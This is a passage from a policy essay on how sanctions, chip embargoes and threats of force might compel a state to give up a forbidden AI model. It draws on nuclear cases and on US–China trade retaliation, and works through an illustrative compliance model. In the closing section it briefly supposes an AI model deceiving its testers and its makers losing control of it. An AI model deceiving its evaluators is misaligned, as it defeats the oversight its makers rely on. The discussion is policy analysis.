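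Scher and colleagues mention stronger tools that they left out of their draft agreement. New chips could require regular approval from several states to keep running, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Regular approval would suit coercion well, because a coalition could stop a violator's data centers quickly and restart them as quickly once it complied, without waiting for a legislature to repeal a law. But every country that bought such chips would have to trust the approving states not to switch them off in an unrelated dispute, and older chips would still run without approval.

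### Protectors

China kept North Korea supplied with oil while voting for sanctions against it. If the United States and China jointly opposed a country that imports its chips, that country would lose its two most useful potential protectors. Russia could still sell it fuel and veto UN sanctions, but could hardly replace the chips it imports.

Much would then depend on whether Washington and Beijing stayed united, and so far they have cooperated little on AI. They agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A news aggregator's summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports a further understanding in November. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over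 AI chips and export controls as unresolved after the same meeting. Neither step commits the two governments to punish a third state. One of them might also tolerate a violation by a friend or customer, as the United States once overlooked Pakistan's bomb program because it needed Pakistan's help.

### Pressing a state that can retaliate

The United States and China need no protector against each other, because each can do the other serious economic harm. Their trade conflict is the best recent evidence of how this works, although it concerns tariffs and technology rather than a broken agreement. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes China's April 2025 export controls on rare earths as retaliation for the American chip controls. Carmakers and chipmakers depend on these metals, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global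 Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Shortages soon threatened production at American and European factories.

The two governments have since moved between truce and escalation. The latest Chinese steps in the table come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and, for gallium and similar materials, from *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper.

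| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States blocks exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
| April 2025 | China requires licenses for exports of seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | China adds five more and extends its controls to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths |
| November 2025 | In a truce, the United States lowers tariffs, China suspends its October controls for a year, and both suspend some other export controls |
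| November 9, 2026 | China extends its suspension to January 10, 2027 |
| November 16, 2026 | The United States announces its new chip rule |
| November 24, 2026 | China extends the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to January 27, 2027 |

China got a truce about seven months after its first rare-earth controls, much faster than any of the nuclear sanctions worked. But the truce left important controls in place on both sides. The United States still restricts advanced chips, and it tightened its rules three days before Trump met Xi. China still requires the licenses it introduced in April 2025, according to Global Rift, and still bans exports of gallium and similar materials for American military use. Each government could hurt the other enough to win a pause, but not enough to make it abandon its controls.

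A country that faces retaliation may also lift its sanctions in exchange for an end to the retaliation, without getting the program reversed. In the truce, each side eased its restrictions largely in return for relief from the other's. The mediators' 2026 plan for Iran had the same weakness, since ending the two blockades would not by itself have dealt with the uranium. If China trained a forbidden model, the United States could block more chip exports and China could stop exporting rare earths. The two might then settle by lifting both embargoes while the model kept running.

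### The value of the model and the size of the demand

By late 1989 South Africa's bombs had lost much of their military purpose. A government might value a forbidden AI model far more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the belief that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage that could overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. A leader who believed this about a model he already had would be roughly as reluctant to give it up as Kim Jong Un has been to give up his nuclear weapons.

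A model that mainly helped to run ministries and companies would be worth much less. Its owner would also lose only its advantage over the older models that Scher and colleagues would let everyone keep using. This permission would reduce what the target has to give up, much as permission to enrich uranium did in the Iran deal.

The violator also has to be able to meet the demand. If the coalition insisted on proof that no copy survived, the violator couldn't provide it. It would expect punishment whatever it did, as Iraq had reason to in 2003, and would have little incentive to start disarming.

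The demand to give up the model would become harder to accept over time. Barnett expects economies and armed forces to grow dependent on advanced AI, so a violator would lose more by giving up its model after a year of use than in the first few weeks. South Africa's economy did not depend on its bombs, and the only jobs that did were in the program itself.

### Believable relief

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes useful assurances about the use of force. A state that attacks a forbidden AI project must announce what would make it stop attacking, and it may not use the attack to change the regime or take territory. Gaddafi had no such protection in 2011. But the draft includes no similar assurances about sanctions, although it expects governments to try sanctions before force.

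Under one of its conditions, an attack ends when the coalition verifies that the threat no longer exists. This is also unworkable for a finished model, because a coalition that suspected a hidden copy could never verify that none remained. Another clause is more practical because it allows the attack to end with the verified surrender or destruction of chips. Sanctions should end on these terms too.

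Unlike oil, new chips would let the violator run a hidden copy of the AI on a large scale, so even a coalition that sincerely meant to lift a chip embargo would hesitate to deliver them. A safer offer would be computing time in monitored data centers abroad. Barnett also recommends this kind of remote access, but because it keeps chips where governments can track them. The coalition could grant access in stages and withdraw it at once if it found evidence of cheating.

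China would have particular reason to doubt an American promise of relief. The United States restricted China's chip supply years before any AI agreement existed, so deleting a model might not restore it.

### Leaders and time

De Klerk gave up bombs that his predecessor had built, and a new government might likewise abandon a forbidden model it had inherited. Foreign governments can't arrange a change of government, but blaming a company could serve the same purpose more quickly. If a company had trained the model without the government's approval, the government could replace the company's managers and comply without admitting that it had broken its word. A government that had ordered the training could also falsely blame the company.

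Economic pressure took years in the nuclear cases. The last column below shows how much the computation needed to train a given model would fall over the same period if it fell by a factor of three each year, the slowest estimated rate Barnett cites.

| Case | Pressure counted from | Concession | Years | Computation needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Banks lose access to SWIFT, March 2012 | Interim deal, November 2013 | 1.7 | 6 |
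| Libya | US ties its sanctions to weapons, 1999 | Announcement, December 2003 | 4.7 | 170 |
| Iran | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | Nuclear deal, July 2015 | 8.6 | 12,000 |
| South Africa | US fuel cut-off, 1975 | Order to dismantle, February 1990 | 15 | 14 million |

No such trend is likely to last fifteen years, and an agreement that banned the relevant research should slow it, so the shortest case, 20 months, is the useful one. Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train. After 20 months, training it would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would still take 16 unmonitored chips more than thirty years. But Barnett's fastest estimate is that the operations needed fall by a factor of sixty each year. At that rate, the same model would take about 10²³ operations after 20 months, and the 16 chips could train it in under three months. A coalition that had made the violator hand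 over its large data centers would then have gained very little.

Nuclear technology didn't get cheaper nearly as fast as AI does, so sanctions could fail for years and still achieve something when they worked. After an AI violation, the threat of sanctions would have to work within months, especially if the model could itself search for better training methods.

### Two invented violators

The compliance rule shows how these conditions combine. With no reward on offer, a government complies when the punishment it can avoid by complying, (p − q)S, is larger than the value of what it would give up, V. The numbers below are assumptions.

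| | Importer facing a US–Chinese coalition | The United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| V | 50 | 100 |
| S | 100 | 60 |
| p | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| q | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Leverage, (p − q)S | 60 | 6 |
| Choice | Complies | Refuses |

For the importer, S is high because it would lose chips, rented computing and its largest trading partners at once. Its p is high because the coalition has agreed to act, but its q is well above zero because the coalition would still suspect a hidden copy. For the great power, V is higher because the model might give it an edge over its main rival. Its S is lower because its economy is large, and its p is lower because it can retaliate. Its q is high because some restrictions would stay in place whatever it did about the model.

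The importer complies by a margin of only 10. Changing one number at a time shows how easily that could go the other way.

| Number changed | Range | Leverage minus V |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.1 to 0.8 | +30 to −40 |
| V | 20 to 90 | +40 to −30 |
| S | 60 to 120 | −14 to +22 |
| p | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 to +20 |

The ranges are also guesses, but they reflect how uncertain each number is. A joint coalition's threat would be believable, so p can't vary much. The outcome depends mostly on q (whether the coalition would accept a settlement it couldn't fully verify) and V (how much the government wanted the model). The importer refuses once q reaches 0.4.

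A government that planned to keep a secret copy would lose less by complying, so its V might be only 35. If the coalition suspected nothing and q stayed at 0.3, that government would accept the settlement even more readily than an honest one. A government's agreement would therefore be poor evidence of its honesty.

For the great power, better promises and firmer threats would not be enough. Even if punishment were certain after refusal and impossible after compliance, leverage would be 60, well short of 100. The other power could also threaten to leave the agreement and train its own model. Suppose the violator would lose 50 if that happened, and the chance of it happening is 95 percent if the violator refuses and 30 percent if it complies. This threat raises leverage from 6 to 38.5. The violator still refuses, and only a large fall in V or a much more painful punishment would change its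 decision.

### How the proposals would enforce an agreement

Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and turning to disruption if those fail. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could then demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend measures ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes. Outside emergencies, governments would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council before using force.

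This procedure would be weakest against the two states most able to break the agreement. The Council decides by consensus, so either state could block a finding, a call for sanctions or a surprise inspection against itself. The draft does let any member with credible evidence use force on its own, so enforcement between the two powers could move quickly from a complaint to a threat of attack on a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT, but they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would prevent a rogue project. This optimism is more plausible for an importer than for a great power.

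Katzke and Futerman think strong enforcement might be unnecessary, because racing to superintelligence would endanger every state, including the winner. In their illustrative payoffs, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The order of the numbers in their table is ambiguous, but this reading fits their argument.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability c, it expects 10c from restraint and 2c + (1 − c) from racing, so restraint is better whenever c is above 1/9.

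The result depends on both governments being afraid. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2, and it would then race regardless of what the other did. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model has probably made a similar judgment. Shared fear may well keep states from breaking an agreement, but it is a weak basis for dealing with a state that has already broken it.

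Barnett emphasizes preventing the training run, the approach that best fits Miller's finding that sanctions work mainly as a threat. Barnett also expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would follow through on enforcement against others. But prevention requires governments to give up benefits before anyone can show them the danger. Barnett admits that nobody knows in advance which model will be too dangerous, and recommends acting early for that reason. Governments have often waited for clearer evidence before acting. If they relied on prevention and then waited too long or missed a secret run, they would have no good way to undo the result.

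Barnett cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the use of force. Their approach relies on rivals threatening to sabotage a dangerous AI project, but once a model has been trained, sabotage can destroy data centers without reaching a hidden copy of the model.

### A model its makers fear

Governments with nuclear programs worried about accidents and about who might inherit their weapons, but not that a bomb would act on its own. An AI model might frighten the people who built it, for example by deceiving its testers. The government could then value the model less, even without foreign pressure.

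Suppose the great power gains 100 from running its model but would lose 500 if it lost control of the model. If officials put the chance of losing control at h, then V = 100 − 500h. The other power's combined leverage is still 38.5.

| Chance of losing control | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Refuses |
| 10 percent | 50 | Refuses |
| 13 percent | 35 | Complies |
| 20 percent | 0 | Complies |

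In this example, a small increase in fear decides the outcome. But real officials would probably disagree about the number. Barnett expects this too, and thinks the danger would be less obvious in models that automate AI research than in models that can do harm directly. Rivalry would also weaken the effect of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will develop it if America does not. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will develop superintelligence anyway.

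A frightened government could also switch the model off and keep a copy, which is easier than deleting it. The copy could be useful later if someone learned how to control it or a rival trained a similar model. The government would have a stronger reason to delete the copy if it worried that thieves or a future government might run it, much as worry about an ANC government may have been a reason to dismantle South Africa's bombs. Without that worry, a feared model would be easier to stop using than a bomb, but not necessarily easier to give up permanently. Even if inspectors confirmed that the known data centers were shut down, the government could restart them when it was no longer afraid.
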